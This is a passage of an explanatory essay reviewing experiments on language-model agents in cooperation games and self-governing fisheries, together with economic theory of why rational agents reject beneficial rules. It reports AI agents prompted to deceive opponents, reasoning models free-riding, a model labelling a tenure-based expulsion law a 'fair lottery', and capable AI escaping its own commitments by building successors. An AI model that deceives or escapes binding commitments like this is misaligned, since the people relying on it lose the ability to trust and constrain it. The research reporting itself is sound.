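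Using reputation well is even harder, because a player should distinguish a partner who exploited someone from a partner who punished an exploiter. That requires the fuller record, yet the models did worse when they had it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that language models may handle long histories badly. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, so each defection made further defections likely.

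The models also did not respond as theory predicts when the game was likely to last longer. When the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma under the simpler version of reputation fell from 1.54 to 1.32.

Which rule works best also depends on the game. In a Stag Hunt, which the researchers ran as a check, average payoffs were about 4.9 out of 5 with reputation but only 4.3 with contracts. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did no better there with contracts than without any rule, perhaps because contracts were too complicated for them.

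A rule can raise the average score without being a Pareto improvement, because some players may end up worse off. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, compared with 1.04 when there was no rule, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation gives. Claude's 0.85 is very uncertain, with a reported error of 0.62 either way. But a loss would be plausible, since contracts can move points from one player to another and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under them.

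The results may also reflect the models' prior familiarity with the games. The models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this could be because the game is simple or because it appears often in training data. In a sample response, Gemini 3 Flash worked out from the payoffs, despite the neutral labels, that it was playing "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". Agents that cooperate in a textbook game might not recognise the same structure in a messy commercial negotiation.

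### Proposing and approving a rule

A mediator or contract helps only if it is well designed. In one sample prompt, the mediator cooperates on behalf of any player who delegates to it, whether or not the other player also delegates. If Column delegates, Row gets 2 by delegating and 3 by defecting independently, so delegation by both is not an equilibrium.

Most of the models' designs avoided such mistakes. Everyone delegating was a Nash equilibrium with 80% to 89% of the mediators proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. 94% of the contracts proposed for the public goods game, and 81% of those for the Prisoner's Dilemma, made cooperation at least as good as any other action, whatever the other players did.

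The Trust Game was harder, with Claude's contracts succeeding 83% of the time and the other models' between 50% and 67%. The owner gains 10 points by keeping all the returns, so the contract must pay at least 10 points more for cooperating than for defecting. A payment large enough for the Prisoner's Dilemma would be much too small here.

In most cases, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time. All players then signed the winning contract even more often. Contracts did better than mediation overall because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not reliably delegate to the winning mediator.

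These results are encouraging for premise 4, but the experiment gave the models little reason to disagree. A contract set the same payments for every player, so no player could propose special payments for itself. Each game also had an obvious cooperative outcome with equal payoffs. The experimenters supplied a voting procedure to select a single mediator or contract, because they expected a severe coordination problem if several similar ones were available at once. Agents without such a procedure would first have to agree on how to choose.

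### When users switch to better models

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever models earned more. They used replicator dynamics, in which a model's share of the population grows when the model earns more than average, and started with equal shares of all six models.

With no rule, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the more cooperative models' share of the population shrank. The average rose to 0.99 under repetition and to about 1 under mediation and contracts. The researchers could not sensibly run this calculation for reputation. Doing well at the start did not guarantee survival. For example, under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff in the initial mixed population but the second-lowest by the end.

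This is the strongest evidence in the study for convergence on cooperation, since selfish choices by users helped cooperation. But the calculation changes only how common each model is, not the models themselves, so it doesn't show what further training for profit would do to them. The population also contained no agent built to defect and reject every contract, so the calculation didn't test whether the population could settle into the bad equilibrium.

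### Reasoning and free-riding

Two studies from 2025 found signs that models cooperate less when they reason more, which is evidence against the idea that greater intelligence leads to cooperation on its own. One of them, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), tested GPT-4o in a single public goods game. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated in 16.

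The effect of reasoning varied across model families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated in 96 of 100 trials with extended thinking, and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 without explicit reasoning.

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, but groups with more o1 models earned less. The prompts did not tell the models that the game would repeat, only that future interactions were uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues told their models that there was an 80% chance of another round, which gave those models more reason to cooperate than o1 had.

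*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let agents choose their rules. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model chose between a group with sanctions, whose members could reward or punish one another, and a group without them. Each copy then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average and almost always chose the group with sanctions. The small reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and chose that group 28% of the time.

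More reasoning effort did not always reduce contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low setting and 12.6 at its high one. But at the high setting its payoff averaged about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. A punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and these groups lost more to punishment than they gained from contributions. The power to punish can therefore leave agents worse off even when they contribute more.

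Tewolde and colleagues found that without a rule rewarding cooperation, the newer models they tested nearly always defected, whether or not they were reasoning models. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. These results count against the simple conclusion that reasoning makes models selfish. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning is the clearest example of a non-reasoning model that defected, because the researchers prompted Qwen3-30B to think step by step. They speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models.

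Differences in the prompts may explain part of the change. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately stated no goal, while Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points. Neither study covers the much newer GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-4o and its successors behaved differently, so these newer models may also behave differently from earlier ones.

### Contributions that ignore the stakes

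In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) show a clear effect of stating a goal. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in a game about a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, everyone loses all their remaining units with probability $p$.

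If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each expects $40(1-p)$, which is 36 when $p$ is 0.1 and 4 when $p$ is 0.9. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when $p$ is below one half and exactly 120 units when $p$ is above it. Everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every level of risk.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could only waste their units. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini's fell from 20 to 1.4, but both still contributed about 20 units at 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk (7.7 units) but an equal share at high risk.

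Several models correctly identified the better strategy when the researchers asked them in separate calls, but they still contributed the same amount. Strong risk aversion might explain this at 10% risk, but it can't explain contributions at zero risk. A rule that works through payoffs needs agents that respond to payoffs, so this cooperation is weak evidence that the same agents would respond well to a better rule.

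Fixed habits also make cooperation fragile in mixed groups. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

The researchers then modelled agents copying whichever model earned more. If the whole population is a single group of six, selection favours Qwen, because the player who contributes least in a group always has the highest expected earnings. At a risk of 90%, groups then reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if someone picks a model at random. In populations of 30, selection favours Gemini at moderate and high risk, and the switch from Qwen occurs with as few as seven or eight agents. Replicator dynamics assume a very large population, so the near-perfect scores that Tewolde and colleagues calculated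 might not hold for a few competing AI systems.

### Programs that opponents can read

Tewolde and colleagues left program games for later work, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had already tested language models in such games (*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, 2025). They first checked whether models could understand a strategy from its code. Models were given 239 programs written by people for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

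They then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs that took the opponent's code as input. After each ten-round game, each agent could read the other's program and rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote more programs that tried to mislead or exploit their opponents, but they did not earn substantially more than the agents they played.

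In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs soon became simpler. The first versions inspected the opponent's code the most, while later versions relied mainly on the opponent's past moves, as tit for tat does. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play. The experiment doesn't show that language models would cooperate in a single encounter by reading each other's code, as FairBot does.

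Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to the three types of agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid, and a player who takes a coin of the other's colour gains one point while the other player loses two. But in this game, the agents told only to maximise their payoff displaced both other types.

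## Why rational agents can refuse a rule that benefits them all

In most experiments with language models, the players knew one another's payoffs, and the experimenters enforced any contract that everyone signed. Agents outside a laboratory may have neither advantage. They can then reason correctly and still reject a rule that would benefit them all. Some gain by hiding what the rule is worth to them, some hold out for a better deal, and some can't trust whoever the rule would make stronger.

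### What a buyer won't admit

In Coase's example, the rancher and the farmer both know what a fence would cost and how much damage the cattle would do. Suppose instead that only the rancher knows the cost, only the farmer knows the damage, and the law doesn't make the rancher pay for the damage. The farmer would then be paying the rancher for a fence, so the farmer has a reason to understate the damage and the rancher has a reason to overstate the cost. If both do this, they may miss a deal that would have benefited them both.

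Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can get rid of this loss. Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one object that they can't divide. Each trader knows its own valuation and treats the other's as an independent random draw. Each valuation could fall anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap. Both traders care only about their average gain, measured in money. Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium that meets all of these requirements:

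- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each trader, knowing its own valuation, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by walking away.
- No outsider puts in any money.

The proof covers every procedure, however many rounds of offers it has. For any procedure, we can imagine a broker who asks each trader for its valuation and then plays that trader's equilibrium strategy on its behalf. If a trader could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained by playing a different strategy in the original procedure, so its original strategy wasn't an equilibrium strategy. The proof therefore only needs to consider schemes in which both traders report honestly.

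Getting a buyer and seller to report their value and cost honestly is expensive. One way to do it is to charge the buyer the lowest value it could have reported and still bought the object, which is the seller's cost. The seller receives the highest cost it could have reported and still sold, which is the buyer's value. If the value is 0.8 and the cost is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.8, and a third party has to cover the remaining 0.5. If value and cost are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no efficient scheme can work with a smaller average subsidy.

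Without a subsidy, the best the traders can do in this example is to trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. They can achieve this by naming prices at the same time and trading at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost $c$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$, and a buyer with value $v$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although a price of 0.5 would have left each of them 0.1 better off.

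To find the average loss, let $g$ be the gap between value and cost. Positive gaps have probability density $1-g$, so the possible gain and the best achievable gain are

$$\int_0^1 g(1-g)\,dg = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \int_{1/4}^1 g(1-g)\,dg = \frac{9}{64}.$$

The traders therefore get about 84% of the available gains. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones worth the least. They do worse if they can trade only through a broker who maximizes profit, because the broker lets them trade only when the gap is at least 1/2.

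| Arrangement | Smallest gap at which they trade | Chance of trade | Average total gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both valuations known | 0 | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | 1/4 | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Profit-seeking broker | 1/2 | 12.5% | 1/12 (half goes to the broker) | 50% |

The theorem depends on its conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade, because no valuations fall between 1 and 3. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two traders can also trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if what they will pay depends strongly enough on their wealth. According to several earlier results cited in that paper, the inefficiency fades away when there are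 many buyers and many sellers. The theorem is most relevant when a few large agents bargain over something that none of them can get elsewhere, as is often the case with a change to the rules they share.

Private information can cause much worse than a 16% loss when the alternative to a deal is war. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that Japan might have got the concessions it wanted by sharing what it knew, but it had no good way to do so. The Russians had no reason to believe a bare announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. A state can make its claims more believable by doing something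 a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but many such actions are believable only because they carry a real risk of war.

### Proof, and who gets to see it

If Japan could have proved its strength safely, it might not have needed to fight. When countries can prove their strength, a rival can learn even the strength of those that don't. Suppose a country's strength is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and a rival offers better terms to a country it believes is stronger. The country can prove its strength without effort or risk. If the rival assumes that silent countries have the average strength of 3, countries with a strength of 4 or 5 will prove theirs. The remaining silent countries then average 2, so a country with a strength of 3 proves it too. The average falls to 1.5, and a country with a strength of 2 does the same. Only a country with a strength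 of 1 stays silent, so the rival can infer its strength as well.

Economists call this unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, list ways it can fail. Proof may take resources to produce, or the rival may be unsure whether a silent country had any proof to offer. Disclosure can also reveal too much, as in their example of two countries on the verge of war. The numbers used here are not from their paper.

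Country A proposes a split of a territory worth 1, and Country B accepts or fights. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting. B wins 80% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, so it expects 0.7 from war if strong and 0.2 if weak. If A thinks the two are equally likely, its best offer is 0.2. A then keeps 0.8 if B is weak and expects 0.1 from war if B is strong, for an average of 0.45, compared with 0.3 from the safer offer of 0.7. So when B is strong they fight, although both would have preferred a split of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B.

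B could show A that it is strong by letting A's inspectors in. But A would then offer exactly 0.7, which is what B expects from fighting, so B would gain nothing. B also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would find out which. With that knowledge, A would launch a surprise attack that it would not risk on a guess. B therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) covers a related case, in which the other party would use full information to take the whole gain for itself. It shows that in some equilibria, a party with evidence it can disclose does worse than if it had none.

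DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. B commits to letting the inspectors in only if A has committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering an agreed split, and A makes the matching commitment. If either commits to anything else, the other reveals nothing to it and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support every efficient outcome in which each player expects, based on its private information, at least the payoff the others could hold it down to. This includes fully efficient trade between Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply because each trader can check what the other discloses, so neither needs an incentive to be honest.

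This is demanding because agents must be able to verify private facts and read one another's commitments while keeping their own secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that an agent who shares its source code may reveal the information it wanted to disclose only under certain conditions. They suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it.

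DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a program that carries out conditional disclosure by simulating the other players, as Oesterheld's program does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Like Oesterheld's, it sometimes cooperates unconditionally, but if it does so 1% of the time, a rival can gain at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff by deviating. They acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency the program needs, and that separately trained neural networks may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

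Greater capability should reduce the problem of private information, because better prediction narrows the range of each party's possible values. Once the two ranges stop overlapping, a fixed price between them always works. For example, if everyone knows that the fence costs between $50 and $70 and the damage is between $90 and $110, a price of $80 suits both parties. But capable agents may also be better at hiding what they know, and they have good reason to if being understood means losing their share of the gain. The problem would disappear completely only if agents could both prove private facts and bind one another to use the proof fairly.

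### Hold-outs and free-riders

Suppose ten agents would each gain 1 point from a new rule, and all of them must sign before it takes effect. Each agent's signature is then worth 9 points to the other nine, so each can demand payment for signing. If one agent demands 3 points, the others still gain by paying. If four agents each demand 3 points, they are asking for 12 points from six agents who would gain only 6 in total. Everyone prefers the rule to no rule, but each of the four would like the other three to drop their demands first.

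The obvious remedy is to let willing agents go ahead without the rest, but then too few may take part. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a truly voluntary agreement has two stages. Each agent first decides on its own whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain with each other. Even perfect bargaining in the second stage doesn't ensure that enough agents join in the first.

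Suppose six agents could buy a monitoring system that costs 5 points and protects all of them. The protection is worth 2 points to each agent, including any that don't help pay. The agents that take part split the cost equally, and they buy the system only if their combined benefits cover it.

| Agents taking part | Payoff to each participant | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.17 | – |
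| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 or fewer | 0 | 0 |

If all six agents take part, any of them can gain by leaving, and this remains true until three are left. Two agents would not pay for the system by themselves, so exactly three taking part is an equilibrium, and the group gets its system. But every agent would rather be one of the three outsiders, and nothing in the game determines which three stay out. If the agents can't settle this and each takes part with the same probability, that probability is about 20% in equilibrium. Three or more then take part only 9% of the time, although the system would cost 5 points and produce 12.

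Agreement is even more fragile when negotiating has a small cost. If each agent loses 0.02 points by attending, the only equilibrium in which all six behave alike is for everyone to stay away. Dixit and Olson report a similar result in their own model of a public good, where outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

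Whether agents reach an efficient outcome can also depend on how many there are. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that two players who can contract freely reach an efficient outcome in every equilibrium that meets their consistency test. With more than two, voluntary participation can make every such equilibrium inefficient. Excluding agents that don't contribute does not always solve this problem. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, give examples in which providers can exclude others from a good, but some agents still do better by letting others provide it and negotiating for access afterwards.

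The six agents could avoid free-riding with a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. Each agent would then sign, because refusing would leave it with nothing instead of 1.17 points. But the agents would need to commit in advance not to continue without one that refused, since the other five could still get 1 point each by doing so. Requiring every signature also gives each agent a veto again, which it could use to hold out for more. Tewolde and colleagues avoided most of these problems by fixing the procedure for contracts in advance, but agents that had to agree on a procedure themselves could hold out at that stage too.

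Greater capability largely leaves this obstacle in place. Easier negotiation helps a little, and agents that can make conditional commitments can make better contracts. But an agent that can commit to joining only if everyone else does can also commit to never joining, or to joining only for a large payment, and a better strategist is better at spotting when that would work. The obstacle is smallest when only two agents are involved.

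### Promising not to use new power

An agreement can fail even when everyone accepts its terms, if it changes who will have power afterwards. Suppose Row and Column share 10 points a round, with 6 for Row and 4 for Column. A new rule would raise the total to 14 but let Column divide it, and Column could keep 10 and leave Row with 4. Column promises to share equally, which would give each of them 7 points and leave both better off. But once the rule is in place, Column would gain 3 points a round by breaking its promise. Row expects this and refuses the rule, because it would end up with 4 points instead of the 6 it gets now.

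Repeated dealings don't solve this, because the rule takes away Row's means of retaliating. Column could instead pay in advance. Over ten rounds, the new rule would take 20 points from Row and give Column an extra 60, so an advance payment of 30 would leave both better off. But Column has been earning only 4 points a round and may not have 30. If it tried to borrow them, the lender would face the same risk of a broken promise.

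Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not A Political Coase Theorem?*, considers this problem central to politics. Two companies can ask a court to enforce their contract, but no outside agency can force those who hold political power to keep promises about how they will use it. Countries face the same difficulty with each other. Powell (2006) gives the example of the Munich Crisis, where the fate of Czechoslovakia would affect the bargaining power of the countries negotiating over it. Powell argues that the same basic mechanism explains wars over such concessions, wars against a rising rival, and attacks meant to gain the advantage of striking first.

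Fearon illustrates the last of these with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because the one who is killed cannot retaliate.

Countries with less extreme preferences can end up in the same position. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 1, each loses 0.1 by fighting, and whichever attacks first wins 70% of the time. Each expects 0.6 from attacking first, so each has reason to attack unless it gets at least 0.6 of the territory. No split gives both that much, even though neither country has any secrets and both know that a lasting peace would be better on average than the war they expect. If attacking first won only 55% of the time, each would need just 0.45, and an equal split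 would keep the peace.

*The Political Coase Theorem* supports the general point with a laboratory experiment in which groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them meant giving some political power to someone else.

Intelligence alone does not remove this obstacle, since Row refuses because it correctly predicts Column's behaviour. It would help if Column could bind its future self. Clifton lists self-modification and the ability to create successors among the features of AI that could change which commitments are credible. Column might hand the division of points to a program that Row can read and neither of them can alter. But if Column can later replace that program, or build a successor that ignores it, Row is no safer than before. The more capable Column becomes, the more ways it may find to do this. People deciding how much power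 to give AI systems would be in Row's position.

### When nobody knows who will gain

A group can also reject a beneficial reform because its members don't know how they will fare. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) gives the example of an economy of 100 people, with 40 in a sector that gains from the reform and 60 in one that shrinks. Each of the 40 gains 0.2. Of the 60, 20 move to the growing sector and also gain 0.2, while the other 40 lose 0.2. Total income rises by 4, and 60 of the 100 people end up better off.

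If everyone knew their own fate, the reform would win a majority. If the 60 know only that a third of them will gain, each expects

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.2) - \tfrac{2}{3}(0.2) \approx -0.067,$$

and all 60 vote against it. They aren't confused or afraid of risk, and they know that a majority would support the reform once it was in place.

Uncertainty can also help pass a reform that leaves most people worse off. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 10 people are certain to gain 0.3 each, while 20 of the other 90 will gain 0.3 each and 70 will lose 0.067 each. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015, so everyone votes in favour. The 70 losers can repeal the reform once they know how it affected them, but if a reform is rejected, people never learn who would have gained from it. Over time, this favours the existing rules. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on the original paper,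 adds that people may move into the activities that benefit from a reform and then vote to keep it.

Fernandez and Rodrik connect their argument to trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of businesses, which later became the reforms' strongest defenders.

Fernandez and Rodrik's argument is about majority voting on reforms that hurt some people, so it doesn't apply to a guaranteed Pareto improvement. If a rule leaves each agent at least as well off however things turn out, no agent's expected gain can be negative, so uncertainty about who will gain most gives nobody a reason to vote against it. Their first reform would become such an improvement if each of the 60 winners paid 0.14 into a fund that gave each of the 40 losers 0.21. Everyone would then come out ahead and could support the reform without knowing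 which group they would be in. But someone would have to tell real losers from people who falsely claimed to have lost, and the winners would have to keep paying after the reform had made them richer.

Better forecasting removes the uncertainty, but whether this helps depends on the voting rule. Under majority voting, it would let the first reform pass and cause the second to fail. Under a unanimity rule, the first reform would fail with or without a forecast, while the second would pass only if the 90 people couldn't tell who would lose.

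## Language-model agents that write their own rules

Tewolde and colleagues let language models vote on contracts and mediators, but the researchers had decided beforehand what a contract or mediator could do. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents much more freedom. Five agents share a fishery, write laws for it as short computer programs, vote on the laws and live under those that pass.

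Rehm's environment, GovSim-SelfGovern, builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In GovSim, language models fish a shared lake, and the fish stock collapses if they catch too much. They can discuss what to do, but their agreements are not binding.

### The fishery and its laws

Each round, every agent decides how much to catch. The fish left in the lake then double, up to the lake's capacity, so a full lake with a capacity of 100 can supply 50 units every round. Each agent needs 7 units a round. An agent that catches less has to make up the difference from its savings, and starves if it can't. The game lasts 12 rounds unless the fish run out first. Rehm tested three levels of scarcity.

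| Level | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Needs of five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 35 |

Under duress, the surplus from the early rounds is just enough to feed everyone for the whole game. Under fatal scarcity, the lake can eventually support only four of the five agents, so harvests alone can't keep everyone alive.

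After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as Python code. A law can change catch limits, penalties, savings, a common treasury or who belongs to the group. A checker runs each law on a copy of the game and sends faulty ones back for repair. The ballot shows a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it. The agents therefore don't have to find their own way to make agreements binding, which was also true in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment.

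Rehm tested two models from each of four developers: Mistral Large 3 and Small 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3.5 122B and Flash, and the Nano and Mini versions of GPT-5.4. All five agents in a run were copies of one model. Each model played five times in each condition, for 40 runs per condition. A run succeeded if it reached round 12 and nobody starved. Expulsion doesn't count as starvation, so a group that expels four of its five members can still succeed.

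### When self-government helped

When fish were abundant, groups succeeded in 75.0% of runs if they could make laws and 52.5% if they couldn't. If making laws had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But Rehm ran six such tests, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21% (p = .211), so the result is encouraging but could still be luck. Four of the nine extra successes came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rose from none in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

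Under duress, 5% of runs succeeded, with or without laws. Under fatal scarcity, self-government raised the success rate from zero to 2.5% (a single run). Extended reasoning before proposing and voting raised the rate under fatal scarcity to 27.5%, as did starting the group with a treasury of 100 units.

Without extended reasoning or a treasury, the agents proposed 2,171 valid laws across the three levels and passed about a quarter of them.

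| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the ballot naming who goes | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion, with the ballot naming nobody | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm concludes that voting on laws, rather than drafting them, stops groups from saving themselves under fatal scarcity. But when one agent could enact laws without a vote, only 15% of runs succeeded. Those groups also enacted slightly fewer laws than groups that voted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

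### Laws that help everyone and laws that sacrifice someone

When fish are abundant, a catch limit that prevents collapse can be a Pareto improvement, leaving every agent better off. An expulsion law isn't a Pareto improvement, because the expelled agent loses its place. The argument for convergence is only that capable agents will adopt changes that benefit them all, so their refusal to expel one another doesn't count against it. Self-interest doesn't fully explain the refusal, though, because when a ballot under fatal scarcity named the agents to be expelled, even the agents who would have been spared voted for the law only 18% of the time, compared with 6% for the named agents.

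A fair lottery over who leaves would improve all five agents' chances of survival before the draw. Self-governing groups under fatal scarcity ended with an average of 0.45 survivors out of five, so each agent had about a 9% chance of lasting to the end. If one agent chosen at random left at the start and the other four fished sustainably, each of the five would start with an 80% chance. Only the loser would have a reason to object, and only after the draw. Laws could use random numbers, but the trial run would carry out the draw, so the ballot would name the loser before anyone voted.

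Among self-governing groups without extra help, the only success came from a law proposed by a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent. The law was described as a "fair lottery", but its code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. The ballot listed four of the five agents for removal, including the one that proposed the law. It passed by three votes to two, and all three votes in favour came from agents on that list. The run counted as a success because nobody starved, but only one agent was left at a lake that could feed four.

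The treasury gives a cleaner test of whether agents adopt an available Pareto improvement. Once the lake has shrunk, five agents together fall 7 units short each round even if they fish sustainably. A treasury of 100 could cover that shortfall for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts, but the agents receive the money only if they write and pass a law to distribute it.

All five agents survived in ten of the 40 runs, and an eleventh run succeeded after an expulsion. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 in three each, and the other five models in none of their 25. Most groups didn't reach the solution that required nobody's sacrifice, even though their laws were binding.

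Many of these failures look like mistakes rather than conflicts of interest. GPT-5.4 Nano proposed no valid laws in this condition. Mistral Small 4 passed a welfare law that topped up poor agents' savings without taking the money out of the treasury. The law got through its trial run because no agent was poor enough to trigger it, but the game later cancelled the payments whenever one was. Across all the models, groups with a treasury also caught more than the lake could replace in 57% of their rounds. More capable agents should make fewer such mistakes, which somewhat supports the idea that capability helps agents find better rules.

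The results with extended reasoning also support it, although reasoning models in the earlier studies were more likely to free-ride. Under fatal scarcity, reasoning raised the pass rate for catch limits from 33% to 87% and for welfare laws from 27% to 62%. But the groups expelled members in all eleven successful runs with reasoning. In the 15 runs where anyone remained at the end, an average of 2.2 agents were left, fewer than the lake could have supported.

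### What voters see on the ballot

Buchanan and Tullock expected people to agree more easily on general rules than on particular decisions. Rehm's agents wrote their expulsion laws in general terms, with 98% naming nobody in the code, but the trial run then showed whom each law would remove. Under fatal scarcity and without extended reasoning, agents voted for expulsion laws they had written themselves 66% of the time when the ballot named only others, and 19% of the time when it named the agent itself.

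To test the ballot's effect directly, Rehm asked models to vote on altered versions of a law that had passed in one of the games. The law cuts catches when fish are scarce, then expels any agent that can't meet its needs. When the expulsion was immediate, the ballot named the agent that would be expelled, and 8% of votes were in favour. When the expulsion would happen only if the stock later fell to 10 units, the ballot listed no effects, and 55% were in favour. When the law protected the struggling agent instead of expelling it, the immediate version got 60% and the delayed version 63%.

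In about two thirds of the votes on the ordinary summary of the delayed version, the model mentioned the expulsion in its reasons, so most of these voters had noticed it. When voters saw the full code instead of a summary, approval fell to 35% for the delayed version and 4% for the immediate one.

Delay also makes expulsion less certain, which is a sensible reason for agents to object to it less. Of 66 delayed expulsion laws that passed in the actual games, only 24 were followed by a removal. A follow-up experiment helps separate the effect of timing from the effect of naming the victim. Immediate expulsion won only 15% approval even when the ballot did not name the one agent who would be expelled, so timing mattered more than naming. Naming the victim of a delayed expulsion lowered approval by 39 percentage points when the victim was the voter and by 6 when it was another agent.

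The laws that agents find easiest to accept may therefore come into force too late. Under fatal scarcity, all seven runs with a first expulsion in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six where it came in the second half of the game. The numbers are small, though, and groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

### Electing a leader instead

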